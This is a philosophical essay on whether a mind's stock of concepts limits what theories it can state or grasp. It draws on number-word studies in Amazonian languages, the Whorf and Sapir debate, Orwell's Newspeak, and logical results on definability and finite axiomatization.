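# Whether a Fixed Stock of Concepts Limits What a Mind Can Understand

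## What it means for a stock of concepts to limit a mind

Concepts are mental representations of kinds, properties and relations, such as DOG, HEAVY or LARGER THAN. (By convention, capitals mark a concept and quotation marks a word.) A mind's stock of concepts is all the concepts it has at a given time, plus any it can build by combining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". Theories consist of thoughts, so a mind that lacks a concept may be unable to form a true theory that needs it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such a limit would be permanent or would last only until somebody invents the missing concept.

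Number is a convenient case because some languages have very few words for it. For *Making up numbers in Pano languages*, Zariquiey, Núñez and colleagues (2025) showed pebbles and small sticks to fifteen speakers of seven closely related languages of western Amazonia and asked how many there were. These languages have two settled words for small exact quantities. The researchers argue that "single" and "pair" translate them better than "one" and "two", because speakers do not use them to count. For three, most speakers said "pair and single", and for four, "pair and pair". For five, most used their word for "hand", though speakers of Marinawa said "pair and pair and single". Above five, the expressions varied between speakers, who accepted eight versions of "seven". When the same people described how they prepare food or medicine, they used Spanish numerals, even for one and two.

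If a people with the older vocabulary and no Spanish kept a herd of 47 animals, they could say that the herd was big. They could see without counting that it was bigger than a neighbour's herd of 20, since the rough sense of quantity that *Dedicated comparatives aid comparisons of magnitude* describes is present from infancy. They could check whether an animal had strayed by setting down a pebble for each one in the morning and pairing pebbles with animals at night. (The Awetý of Brazil have similarly used a knotted string to estimate how long a planned fishing trip will last, according to *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026).) But the herders would have no settled way to tell a visitor that there were 47 animals and not 46. A dictionary of Sharanawa, one of the seven languages, lists expressions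 up to twenty, which is two hands and two feet, and gives a single word, *ichapa*, for anything more.

### Word, concept and theory

The herders may still have the concept of 47, or of exact number. A person can have a number word without the concept, or the concept without the word. In *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group*, children could almost always recite further up the list of number words than they could correctly count out objects on request. And the herders with their pebbles seem to have at least the concept of two collections matching exactly, whether or not they have a word for it. Experiments can test how far lacking a number word goes with lacking the concept. The best-known results come from the Pirahã, another Amazonian people, whose three quantity words mean roughly one, roughly two and many. In *Number as a cognitive technology*,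 Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã speakers succeeded on several exact matching tasks but had trouble when the sets were large or they had to rely on memory.

According to *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025), naming a concept lets people share it and combine it with other people's named concepts, which they can't do with a concept that stays implicit in one person's head, however well it works. Among the herders, for example, one old man may be able to tell at a glance that animals are missing, but he needs a rule to teach his grandchildren to do the same.

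Stating a theory takes more than having a concept for each case it covers. A herder might have a separate concept for every quantity up to 47 and still be unable to say that when two herds merge, the total is the same whichever herd comes first. This law covers all quantities, including ones nobody has ever met, so stating it requires the general concept NUMBER and some concept of adding. Without these, the herder could report case after case in which the law held, such as merging the goats and the sheep, but could not say what the cases have in common.

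Two further terms make the difference between 47 and NUMBER precise. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) call a concept primitive for a mind that does not define it in terms of other concepts, so a concept that is primitive for one person may be a compound for another. A concept is definable if a combination of concepts already in the stock can replace it everywhere. In an example Rule and Piantadosi borrow from a model of how children learn words, someone with CAUSE, GO and UP can build LIFT, since x lifts y when x causes y to go up. A mind can form a very large set of compounds from a handful of such primitives and a few ways of joining them. The expressive power of its stock is the range of thoughts or statements that the mind can form in this way.

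By this standard, the herders can define 47 as twenty-three pairs and a single, because they have PAIR, SINGLE and AND. (The real word for "single" sometimes means "a few", but the imagined herders use theirs strictly.) Learning the word "forty-seven" from a trader would not increase their expressive power. They cannot define NUMBER in the same way, because joining pairs and singles always gives a particular quantity, never the idea of quantity in general. Unless something else in their stock supplies that idea, they need a new primitive. The same problem occurs in mathematics. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* gives the example of an instruction to count the points of a network at which an odd number of lines meet, which cannot be formulated in a language that lacks the right primitives.

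### Three kinds of limit

"They can't understand it because they lack the concepts" can therefore mean at least three things.

A mind faces an expressive limit when it cannot state a theory at all with its present stock of concepts. It faces a practical limit when it could state the theory, but the statement would be too long to find, hold in mind or prove. It faces an acquisition limit when it has no way to ever acquire a concept the theory needs.

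The size of the herd illustrates a purely practical limit. The herders have every concept they need to express it. But if they spell it out with "and" between the terms, they need "pair" twenty-three times, "single" once and "and" twenty-three times. That is 47 words, which is no improvement on pointing at the animals one by one. To be sure that the number was 47 and not 45, a listener would have to keep track of how many times he had heard "pair", and he has no convenient way to do that.

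Rule and Piantadosi show how a mind can get past this kind of limit. They imagine a mind that can combine no more than five symbols at once. It can't form a thought that needs six until it groups some of the symbols into a chunk, names the chunk, and uses the name as one symbol. When counting the herd, this mind can at first get no further than five pairs, or ten (not counting the "and"s as symbols). If it names "pair and pair and single" HAND, and then names four hands WHOLE BODY, it can express 47 in four symbols, as two whole bodies, a hand and a pair. Rule and Piantadosi count this as a real gain in expressive power for a mind with limited resources, but grant that a mind with unlimited memory and time would have gained nothing. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) applies the same idea to how people come to understand one another's beliefs and desires. In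 its account, a new construct lets a thinker with limited resources write mental "programs" that were previously too complex. On the definitions used here, these are all ways around a practical limit, because an unlimited mind could have stated the same thing in the old stock.

The law about merging herds illustrates an expressive limit without a practical one, since it fits in a short sentence once someone has NUMBER. There need not be an acquisition limit either. The Shipibo-Konibo, who speak another Pano language, borrowed every numeral above two from Quechua, possibly in the first half of the eighteenth century. Zariquiey and colleagues report that Shipibo-Konibo children now use a full decimal system that runs into the thousands. This does not prove that the borrowers lacked the concept of number beforehand, but it makes it hard to believe that speakers of a Pano language could never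 acquire it.

The acquisition limit is harder to isolate. Suppose the herders' minds could never acquire NUMBER, whether through teaching, trade or invention. Then they could never state a theory that needs NUMBER, so they would have an expressive limit as well as an acquisition limit. The two separate only if the herders can refer to number by description. Suppose traders scratch a mark for each herd they see, and the herders notice the marks and say, "When two herds have the same mark, the animals pair off with none left over." This statement is true, short and uses only concepts they have, so neither an expressive nor a practical limit prevents them from making it. Yet they may never acquire the concept that the marks express. They could not work out, for instance, which mark the traders would give to two herds driven together. They would be able to describe number but not grasp it, in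 the sense of being able to reason with it. Much of what people say about subjects they have only heard of is probably like this.

### Hume and Wittgenstein

The worry is much older than the research on number words. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that the mind seems free to imagine anything but can only rearrange what experience has supplied. We can think of a golden mountain because we have met gold and mountains, and a man blind from birth has no idea of colour. In the terms above, experience supplies the primitives, and a concept that is neither a primitive nor a combination of primitives lies beyond an acquisition limit. Hume allowed one exception, which he thought too minor to matter: someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably supply the missing shade. Wittgenstein (1922), in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, wrote that "the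 limits of my language mean the limits of my world." His next remark gives a reason why such a limit is hard to notice, which is that to say in logic what the world does not contain, one would have to consider its limits from the other side as well. Similarly, the herders cannot list the theories they are missing, because they would need the missing concepts to write the list. The comparison is loose, because Wittgenstein was writing about the limits of logic, which no speaker can get past, whereas a people with few number words can learn more of them from a trader.

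### The argument that people can invent what they lack

The usual reply appeals to what people have done about missing concepts in the past. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Anyone who states a theory does so in concepts that they have.
2. People have often lacked the concepts that a true theory needed.
3. They then invented those concepts.
4. The process by which they invented them has no ceiling.
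5. So no true theory is out of people's reach for want of concepts.

The expressive limit comes from Premise 1, that theories need concepts, which both sides of the dispute accept. Premise 1 holds only if "having" a concept includes being able to build it. Otherwise the herders could not say how many animals they own, and they can, though it takes a long description.

Premise 2, that people have often lacked what they needed, could concern an expressive limit or a practical one. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, people had no means of representing quantities precisely for most of our species' roughly 200,000 years. If exact quantities were definable from concepts those people already had, then the inventors of numerals supplied abbreviations, which were very useful but are not evidence that anyone has got past an expressive limit. Rule and Piantadosi would treat every historical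 case this way, because they think that concepts are computations and that human minds can already express any computation in principle. Someone who thinks that NUMBER was a new primitive will read the same history as a series of expressive limits that people overcame.

Premise 3, that people invented the missing concepts, bears on the acquisition limit for one concept at a time. If people lacked a primitive concept and later had it, some process gave it to them, though that process is less clear than the premise suggests. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that it cannot be learning, because a learner would already need the concept to form a hypothesis about it. This difficulty is less pressing if the new concepts were compounds of old ones, but then premise 3 describes people getting around practical limits.

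The argument depends most on premise 4, which is about the acquisition limit in general. "No ceiling" can mean that a mind can always invent more concepts or, more strongly, that its inventions leave no gaps. A herder who has lost the concept SINGLE and builds quantities out of PAIR alone can always reach a larger quantity by adding another pair, but he will never reach 47, because it is odd. Similarly, a process can produce new concepts forever and still leave some out, so the conclusion needs the stronger claim. One would expect a long record of successful inventions whether or not that claim is true.

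Even if the conclusion is true, it rules out only permanent expressive limits and acquisition limits. The words "for want of concepts" leave open the possibility of practical limits. We could have every concept needed for a true theory, as the herders do for "pair and pair and pair", and still never understand it because it runs to billions of terms and no set of chunks makes it much shorter.

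## Whether inherited words bound thought

People learn most of their words from others, and in doing so they learn distinctions that earlier speakers found useful. Linguistic relativity is the idea that speakers of different languages therefore think differently. In the strong version, a language determines what its speakers can think. In the weak version, it makes some thoughts easier than others by directing attention, helping memory or saving time.

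The strong version would impose an expressive limit on anyone whose language lacks the right words. It might also impose an acquisition limit, since people would have to invent the missing concepts while thinking in the language that lacks them. That would weaken the argument that people can always invent the concepts they need. The weak version implies only practical limits.

### Whorf's strong and weak versions

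The idea is often called the "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis", after the linguist Edward Sapir and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf. The strong wording comes mostly from Whorf. In *Science and Linguistics* (1940), he called grammar "the shaper of ideas" and argued that speakers of a language are parties to an unspoken agreement about how to divide up nature, whose terms are "absolutely obligatory". From this he drew a principle of relativity, which holds that people who see the same evidence may still picture the world differently unless their languages are similar or "can in some way be calibrated".

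Whorf explained why speakers do not notice the agreement by imagining a people who can see only the colour blue. They would have words for light and dark shades but no word for blue, and they could not state the rule that they see only blue, because they have never met an exception to it. A person who knows only one family of languages is in a similar position with its grammar. But the comparison exaggerates that person's limits, because a monolingual English speaker can learn another language, as Whorf did, while no amount of study would let the blue-seers see another colour.

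Whorf's main example was Hopi, a language of the American Southwest, which he called "timeless". According to him, Hopi verbs mark whether the speaker is reporting an event, expecting one or stating a general law, rather than past, present and future. He then imagined a physics that speakers of such a language might build, with no variable for time or velocity but with a quantity called intensity. If a visiting scientist tried to explain the velocity of a chemical reaction, his hosts would take "velocity" for a foreign word for intensity. If he compared a fast reaction to a fast horse, they would point out that the horse moves over the ground while the material in the beaker stays where it is.

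The story gives little support to the strong thesis. Whorf describes both systems in English, clearly enough for an English reader to see where the hosts and the visitor misunderstand each other. The physics and the conversation are imaginary, and he reports no actual Hopi speaker who failed to understand velocity. He infers a difference in thought from a difference in grammar, which assumes the link he needs to establish. He may also have been wrong about the grammar. In *Hopi Time*, the linguist Ekkehart Malotki (1983) documented Hopi expressions for time over more than six hundred pages, and found that the language does have a tense, which separates the future from the past and present.

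Whorf also mentions that Chinese and Turkish scientists describe the world in the same terms as Western scientists. He says their agreement does not independently confirm the Western system, because they have "taken over bodily" that system. He may be right, but they adopted the whole system even though their native grammar is, on his account, very unlike English, so their grammar did not stop them from acquiring its concepts.

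Whorf (1941) is more cautious in the other essay that people usually cite, *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*. He begins with fires he investigated for insurers. Workers took great care around full gasoline drums but smoked near drums they called "empty", which were perhaps more dangerous because they held explosive vapour. A pile of "scrap lead" beside a melting pot caught fire because it still had paraffin paper between the sheets. The workers were capable of understanding both dangers. Anybody can understand that a drum with no liquid in it may be full of vapour, but the word "empty" made this easier to overlook.

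Whorf then argued that grammar has similar effects on a larger scale. We can see ten men at once, but we experience ten days only one at a time. Because English uses the same plural for both, he thought, its speakers come to picture time as a row of identical units, like bottles. By his account, Hopi speakers say that someone left after the tenth day, and think of time as a "getting later". He concluded that concepts of time and matter depend on language, but that people probably perceive space in much the same way whatever they speak. He wrote that absolute simultaneity would be either very difficult to express under the Hopi conception, or impossible and meaningless. The first would be a practical limit and the second an expressive one, and he did not say which he meant.

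Whorf thought speakers could move beyond the concepts of their language. European physicists had found facts that did not fit the concepts of European languages, and he wrote that scientists were trying to frame a new language to deal with them. He complained that this takes a long time, because a language is a system and large parts of it change slowly.

### Newspeak

If words fixed thought, a government could abolish a thought by abolishing the words for it. Orwell's *The Principles of Newspeak*, the appendix to his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), describes a dictatorship that tries to do this. Its rulers design a language, Newspeak, in which a heretical thought should be "literally unthinkable, at least so far as thought is dependent on words". The qualification beginning "at least" matters because the strong thesis is that thought depends on words completely.

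In Newspeak, the word "free" can be used only in statements such as "This dog is free from lice." "All mans are equal" is grammatical, but it means that all men have the same size, weight or strength, which is as plainly false as saying that they all have red hair. A single word, "crimethink", covers every idea connected with liberty and equality. A speaker can therefore recognise an idea as heretical but has no words to develop it.

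Orwell saw that Newspeak's designers have to do more than delete words. They also have to prevent speakers from reaching the forbidden meanings "by indirect methods". In the terms of the previous section, they have to make POLITICAL FREEDOM undefinable from the concepts that remain. This is hard because Newspeak keeps a vocabulary for everyday objects and actions and a prefix for negation. A speaker who can say that guards hit men who speak against Big Brother can presumably also say that in some other place men speak and guards do not hit them. This is a start on a theory of liberty, and it uses no forbidden word. Orwell would reply that everyday words in Newspeak are too rigid for political discussion, so a heretic can say "Big Brother is ungood" but cannot support it with an argument. If the argument would just take too long, the limit is practical. The limit is expressive only if no combination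 of the remaining words could make the argument, which Orwell asserts but does not show. He also lets hostile ideas survive in a "vague wordless form", so even in Oceania some thought happens without words.

Orwell compares a person who grows up with Newspeak to someone who has never heard of chess and so doesn't know the second meanings of "queen" and "rook". But a person who has never heard of chess can learn it in an afternoon. The Party is safe because it has rewritten the history books, nobody is left to teach the old meanings, and the police deal with anyone who might revive them. Newspeak's vocabulary shrinks every year because officials keep cutting it, whereas speakers of real languages mostly add words when they want them.

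### The reply that any language can grow

Several linguists and philosophers have argued that no language limits what its speakers can express, because speakers add words in this way. But they make different assumptions about how a speaker comes to have the concept that a new word expresses.

Sapir (1924) held that every language has "formal completeness", meaning that its grammar can handle whatever a speaker may want to communicate, however bizarre, without new grammatical forms. A language may lack the words, but speakers can borrow them, extend the meanings of old ones or coin new ones. Sapir's test case was Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Nobody could translate it directly into Eskimo or Hottentot (his names), because speakers had not needed the philosophical terms. Sapir blamed the speakers rather than their languages for the missing vocabulary, and he saw nothing in the grammar of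 either language that would obscure Kant's thought. "Causation", for instance, turns an action into a thing, and a language that can make "laughter" out of "laugh" already has the pattern for that.

Sapir distinguished expressing a causal relation from thinking about causality as such. English speakers express a causal relation when they say that someone felled a tree, meaning caused it to fall. In Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island, every verb form has a causative counterpart. Sapir considered thinking about causality as such to be conscious, laborious and late to develop. A speaker whose grammar can accommodate the word "causation" therefore still has to form the concept, and Sapir assumes that this is possible without explaining how it happens.

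Sapir compared moving between languages to moving between coordinate systems in geometry, where the points stay the same and only the way of referring to them changes. *The Grammarian and His Language* ends with an example of how large that change can be. Nootka has no verb that corresponds to "fall", so its speakers report a falling stone with a verb form that means something like "it stones down". Sapir called this the relativity of concepts, and he evidently thought it compatible with formal completeness, since both sentences report the same event. The comparison with geometry works if every language has enough axes. Two axes can locate every point on a sheet of paper, whichever way they are turned, but they can't locate a point above it. Lacking a primitive concept is like lacking an axis, and rearranging the existing concepts won't supply it.

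Roman Jakobson put the claim more sweepingly in 1959, writing in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* that "all cognitive experience and its classification is conveyable in any existing language". When a language lacks a word, speakers can borrow one, coin one or describe the thing in a roundabout way. Writers of Chukchee, a language of northeastern Siberia, rendered "screw" as "rotating nail", "steel" as "hard iron" and "watch" as "hammering heart".

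Jakobson held that grammar determines what speakers have to mention and leaves them free to mention anything else. An English speaker can say "I hired a worker" without indicating whether the worker was a man or a woman or whether the hiring was completed, but a Russian translator needs to know both. The English speaker can supply these facts if asked. Jakobson added that speakers will constantly attend to whatever their grammar requires them to mention, which is more or less the weak thesis.

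Jakobson also addressed how people understand words for things they have never encountered. Bertrand Russell had written that nobody can understand "cheese" without some acquaintance with cheese. Jakobson replied that people from a culture without cheese can understand the word if they know that it means food made of pressed curds, and know what curds are. This works for CHEESE, which can be defined from FOOD, PRESS and CURD. It doesn't show that a definition could supply a primitive concept, because a primitive concept has no definition in simpler terms. The Chukchee coinages are even weaker evidence. "Hammering heart" works as a name for a watch among people who already know what a watch does, but it would not tell someone who had never seen one that a watch divides the day into equal hours.

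The philosopher John Searle built a similar claim into his theory of language. His principle of expressibility, in *Speech Acts* (1969), is that whatever can be meant can be said. Where a language is not up to the job, speakers can "in principle at least" enrich it with new terms. Navarro-Reyes (2009), in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, stresses that this is a claim about what is possible in principle: at any given moment a speaker may well have no suitable expression. He also explains why it seems so hard to refute. To produce a counterexample, a critic would have to identify a content that nobody can express, and would seem to have to express it in order to identify it. (Donald Davidson made a related argument against the idea that people could have wholly different conceptual schemes.)

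Searle's principle, though, is only that speakers who already mean something have a way to put it into words. It doesn't cover thoughts that nobody has had. If the herders of the previous section have never formed the concept of NUMBER, they aren't struggling to say something about it, so the principle is true of them but doesn't help them.

Jerrold Katz's version does cover thoughts that nobody has had. In *Effability and Translation*, Katz (1978) claimed that every proposition is the meaning of some sentence in every natural language. On his view, when a translator finds no suitable word, the vocabulary has a temporary gap. He relied on a theory that word meanings break down into simpler elements, which all human languages share. If Katz was right, every new word abbreviates something speakers could already have said at greater length, so a missing word can impose only a practical limit.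 But his claim then largely depends on whether the shared elements are enough to express every true proposition. If they aren't, all human languages will have the same gap, and comparing Hopi with English won't reveal it.

A more recent essay, *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, reaches a similar view by analogy with programming languages. A programmer can reproduce in one general-purpose language anything that another can do by writing an interpreter for the second language in the first, though the result may be very long. On this view, natural languages are about equal in what they can express, and special notations help because they shorten the common operations of one field. Multiplication is possible with Roman numerals, for example, but easier with Arabic ones. The analogy describes practical limits well, but it doesn't show that there are no other limits, because programming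 languages are equivalent only once each has a sufficient set of basic operations. Whorf's defenders would dispute the assumption that every natural language has an equivalent set for thought.

The same essay dismisses the known effects of language on thought as slight, citing emphasis in colour perception as an example. Experiments on colour largely support this, but the effects found in experiments on number are harder to dismiss.

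### Two words for blue

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this distinction affects how fast people tell blues apart. About fifty people took part, roughly half of them native speakers of Russian and half of English. On each trial, they saw three blue squares and picked which of the lower two matched the one above.

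The Russian speakers answered faster when the two lower squares fell on different sides of the *goluboy*/*siniy* boundary than when both had the same name. The English speakers showed no such advantage. Silently rehearsing a string of digits during the task removed the Russian speakers' advantage, but remembering a visual pattern did not. This suggests that the Russian speakers were silently using the words as they compared the colours.

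The effect is a fraction of a second on a task that both groups could do. English speakers can see the difference between a light and a dark blue, and can say "light blue" if they need to. Even this small effect may not be reliable. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, controlled the colours more tightly and did not find the advantage. If the effect is real, it supports only the weak thesis.

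### Exact quantities without number words

The number experiments test whether there is anything that people without number words cannot do at all. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Peter Gordon tested at most seven adults among the Pirahã, whose three quantity words are all inexact. In one task he laid out a row of batteries and asked the participant to lay out the same number. In another he dropped nuts into a can, took them out one at a time and asked after each whether any were left. People did well with two or three objects and worse as the number grew towards ten. Their answers centred on the right number, with a spread of about 15 per cent, as one would expect if they were estimating. Gordon presented this as a rare case in which the strong thesis holds.

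Frank and colleagues, whose Pirahã study the previous section introduced, got a milder result with fourteen adults and sets of four to ten objects. Participants could match a row of spools of thread with a row of balloons when they could see both rows. They estimated when the researchers hid the spools, turned the row at right angles or dropped the objects into a can. They seemed to understand exact matching but to lack a way of keeping track of a quantity across a gap in time or space. This is a practical limit, so Frank and colleagues described number words as a "cognitive technology".

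The two studies conflict on the simplest task, plain matching, so Everett and Madora (2012) repeated it in *Quantity recognition among speakers of an anumeric language*. Like Gordon, they found that people could not consistently match more than three objects, even with everything in view. They suggested that Frank's participants had done better because Madora had earlier worked on numbers with people in that village, using number words she had made up from Pirahã ones. If so, the disagreement is evidence that new words help, but the villagers would also have had practice at matching, which could also explain their better results.

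Another Amazonian people, the Mundurukú, have words for numbers up to about five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 Mundurukú and ten French speakers. The Mundurukú were nearly as good as the French at comparing clouds of up to eighty dots and at judging whether two sets together came to more than a third. In a test of exact subtraction, the researchers showed some dots going into a can and some coming out, then asked how many remained. The Mundurukú failed when the starting number was above four or five. The answer was always none, one or two, so they failed because they had to keep track of a starting number such as six while dots were removed, not because they lacked a word for the answer.

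All these results have an alternative explanation. People who have little use for exact quantities will neither coin words for them nor practise keeping track of them, so the lack of words may not be what limits them. *Numerical thought with and without words* (Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues, 2008) gives this doubt some support. It reports that children aged four to seven who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, two Australian languages with very few number words, did as well on tasks with up to nine objects as indigenous children who spoke English.

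Deaf people in Nicaragua who have never learned a conventional language help to separate the two explanations. They communicate with their families in their own gestures, called homesign, but they live in a society that uses exact numbers, and they hold jobs and handle money. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied four such adults. All four used their fingers to communicate about quantities, but above three they did not reliably hold up the right number of fingers or match one set of objects to another in number. So having a use for exact numbers is evidently not enough to master them. However, the sample is very small, and homesigners lack a whole conventional language, not only its number words.

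Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided most of these comparisons by studying one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, among whom some adults can count much further than others. The researchers measured how far each of thirty adults could count, gave them a matching task, and estimated the number at which each person switched from exact matching to approximation. By this estimate, no one matched exactly beyond the highest number they could count to. Differences in language and culture cannot explain this, since everyone shared both. Schooling might explain some of it, because people who went to school usually count further and have more practice at tests, but it is less clear why practice alone would stop helping at the highest number a person can count to.

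### What learning to count changes

Pitt and colleagues take their result to mean that language makes exact number concepts possible. The result could reflect a limit on which concepts people have or on how well they can use them. Suppose an adult counts correctly to twelve and begins to estimate at thirteen. She has the concepts TWELVE and ONE and some way of joining them, so on the definitions used here THIRTEEN is already in her stock, but she lacks a quick and reliable way to use it. If number words are tools for keeping track, we would expect her limit to move up by one with each new word. But if she had learned the twelve words as a routine, without seeing that each stands for one more than the last, she might lack the concept THIRTEEN itself.

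The evidence on the Pirahã is more evenly balanced. If Frank and colleagues are right that people without counting words can match sets in plain view, then the Pirahã have the idea of an exact match and need only a way to store the quantity. If Everett and Madora are right, the idea may depend on the words, or on the practice that comes with them, and the limit could be expressive.

There is no sign that lacking number words permanently prevents people from learning to track exact quantities. In *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, Flaherty and Senghas (2011) gave thirty deaf and ten hearing people eleven matching and counting tasks. Those who had memorised a sequence of number signs could keep track of exact quantities, even when the signs were unconventional. Some had learned to do this as adults. The Shipibo-Konibo may have made a similar change as a people when they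 borrowed their numerals from Quechua.

Knowing the number words is not enough, however. A learner also has to connect their sequence with the sizes of sets, and the experiments with adults mostly show the difference between people who have made that connection and people who have not. Psychologists disagree about how children get from reciting the number list to using it.

The experiments with the Mundurukú and the Tsimane' also tested only particular quantities. Nobody asked the participants whether any two sets, whatever their size, come to the same total regardless of which is counted first. The herders needed the general concept NUMBER to state that law. A person could learn to match thirteen batteries perfectly without having that concept.

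## What a new concept adds to a theory

The herders can define THIRTEEN, as six pairs and a single, but they apparently cannot define NUMBER. Logicians have exact tests for whether a term in a language can be defined from others, and these tests also apply to concepts if we treat a mind's stock of concepts as its vocabulary.

### Two tests of a definition

Suppose we have the word "parent" and add "grandparent", defining a grandparent as a parent of a parent. On the traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out, a proper definition must meet two requirements. The first is eliminability, which means that, given the definition, every sentence containing the new term is provably equivalent to one without it. For example, we can replace "Some grandparents are farmers" with "Some parents of parents are farmers". The second is conservativeness,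 which means that the definition doesn't let us prove any sentence in the old vocabulary that we couldn't already prove.

Some apparent definitions fail because they produce contradictions. Suppose we define a number as "G" when it is greater than y and less than 10, but forget to specify y. The definition then holds for every value of y, so we can prove that 5 is G by setting y to 3, and that 5 is not G by setting y to 7. In standard logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, including sentences that have nothing to do with numbers.

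A definable concept therefore never lets a theory express something it couldn't express before. Anyone who can state a theory with GRANDPARENT could already state an equivalent theory with PARENT, and adding GRANDPARENT leads to no new conclusions about parents. The encyclopedia grants that a definition may still add a "conceptual resource", since we now have a single predicate where we had only whole sentences. But sentences that use the new predicate are true in exactly the same circumstances as the ones they replace.

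Whether a term is definable depends on what is already in the language. In ordinary arithmetic, we can define powers with two equations, m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m. The second equation uses powers to define powers, but a theorem of arithmetic turns the pair into a definition that passes both tests. We cannot define multiplication from addition in the same way, at least in first-order logic, the standard system in which "all" and "some" range over things but not over properties of things. The equations would be m × 0 = 0 and m × (n + 1) = (m × n) + m, but if addition is all we have, no such theorem is available and we cannot eliminate multiplication. Calling it "repeated addition" does not define it, because addition alone does not include the idea of repeating something n times, for any n.

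Pointing can also introduce a term that we can't eliminate. In the encyclopedia's example, someone points to an insect on a bush and names it "Charlie". The language may have had no earlier way to pick out that insect. Bertrand Russell thought that all definitions in empirical science eventually lead back to terms introduced by pointing, which is close to Hume's view that experience supplies our primitives. According to the encyclopedia, nothing in the logic of pointing supports this picture. Number in general is also harder to point at than an insect is.

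### Saying that there are infinitely many things

Logic also provides a small, fully worked example of what a new primitive can do. In a language whose only relation is identity, speakers can say whether things are the same or different, and they have "and", "not", "all" and "some". They can say that there are at least two things by saying that there is an x and a y and that x is not y, and at least three by adding a z that is neither. Pakhomov and Visser (2017), in *On a question of Krajewski's*, use the name INF for the theory that contains such an axiom for every number. The axioms are all true only if there are infinitely many things, but the theory needs infinitely many axioms to express this.

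No finite list of sentences in this language could replace INF. Suppose one long sentence had exactly the same consequences as INF. Then we could prove that sentence from INF. A proof has finitely many steps, so it would use only finitely many of the axioms, perhaps none beyond "there are at least 1,000 things". The sentence would then be true in a world of exactly 1,000 things, so it would not mean that there are infinitely many.

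Now add one relation, "comes before", and three axioms:

1. Nothing comes before itself.
2. If a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c.
3. Everything comes before something.

Any thing a comes before some thing b (axiom 3), and b is not a (axiom 1). Likewise, b comes before some thing c, which is not b. Then a also comes before c (axiom 2), so c is not a either. We can continue like this forever and always reach something new, so there are infinitely many things.

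All three axioms are necessary. Without axiom 1, a single thing that comes before itself would satisfy the others. Without axiom 2, three things in a circle would satisfy the others, as when rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Without axiom 3, a single thing that doesn't come before anything would satisfy the others.

Speakers whose only concept is identity cannot define "comes before". Identity applies to all things in the same way, so whatever they can say about two different things a and b is equally true of b and a. If they could define "comes before", then whenever a came before b, b would also come before a. By axiom 2, a would then come before itself, which axiom 1 rules out.

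The new relation, "comes before", is conservative, meaning that it lets us prove nothing new in the old vocabulary. We can arrange any infinite collection in an order that satisfies the three axioms, so anything they imply about identity alone is true of every infinite collection and already followed from INF. But the relation does let us state the whole theory in finitely many axioms.

The speakers can assert any axiom on the list, but they can't assert all of them. The sentence "for every number n, there are at least n things" would do that, but it uses NUMBER, a concept they don't have. Similarly, the herders can report the law about merging herds for the goats and the sheep, but not for herds in general.

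Whether a new concept helps depends on the concepts a mind already has. The speakers had only identity, so they needed a relation. According to Pakhomov and Visser, it follows from a result of the logician Thoralf Skolem that a sentence using only identity and properties, such as RED or HEAVY, can never require the world to be infinite unless it is contradictory. But if the speakers' language had started with a linear order, like the order of points along a line, and no way of saying in a finite theory that there are infinitely many points, one new property would have been enough. They could call some of the points "marked", and state that at least one point is marked and that either every marked point has another marked point to its right or every marked point has another marked point to its left.

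### The theorem of Kleene, Craig and Vaught

Stephen Kleene (1952) proved that the same thing works for a very large class of theories in *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols*, and Craig and Vaught (1958) developed his result further in *Finite Axiomatizability using additional predicates*. The version that covers INF applies to any theory in first-order logic that has a finite vocabulary, has axioms that a computer program could list (though the list may never end), and can be true only of infinite collections. For every such theory, some theory with finitely many axioms and one additional two-place relation has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary. The condition about infinite collections is unnecessary if identity is not part of the logic.

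The logician Richard Zach has sketched the proof. We use the new vocabulary to set up enough arithmetic to give every sentence of the old language a code number. We then add one predicate for being a true sentence of the old language and another for being an axiom of the old theory. The one sentence "all the axioms are true" can now replace the endless list of axioms. Similarly, someone who agrees with every line of a long book can say "everything in it is true" instead of reading it aloud. With some further coding, a single relation can replace all the new predicates.

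A new concept can let a finite list of axioms replace an infinite one. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, has a separate axiom for each property its language can express. According to this axiom, if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. No finite list in the same vocabulary has the same consequences, but adding a concept of truth for arithmetical sentences makes such a list possible.

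This helps the argument that people can invent the concepts they lack. If a program could list a theory's axioms, adding one relation is enough to state the theory finitely. A larger theory of this kind does not require more new concepts, and Hazen (2001) pointed out that it does not require a stronger logic either.

But Pakhomov and Visser note that a theory can have a finite extension of this kind only if a program could list the theory's axioms. The set of all truths about adding and multiplying whole numbers does not meet this condition, as follows from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski. So no consistent finite theory in first-order logic has all of those truths as consequences, whatever new concepts it contains. This isn't a shortage of concepts in the ordinary sense, since each of the truths is about adding and multiplying.

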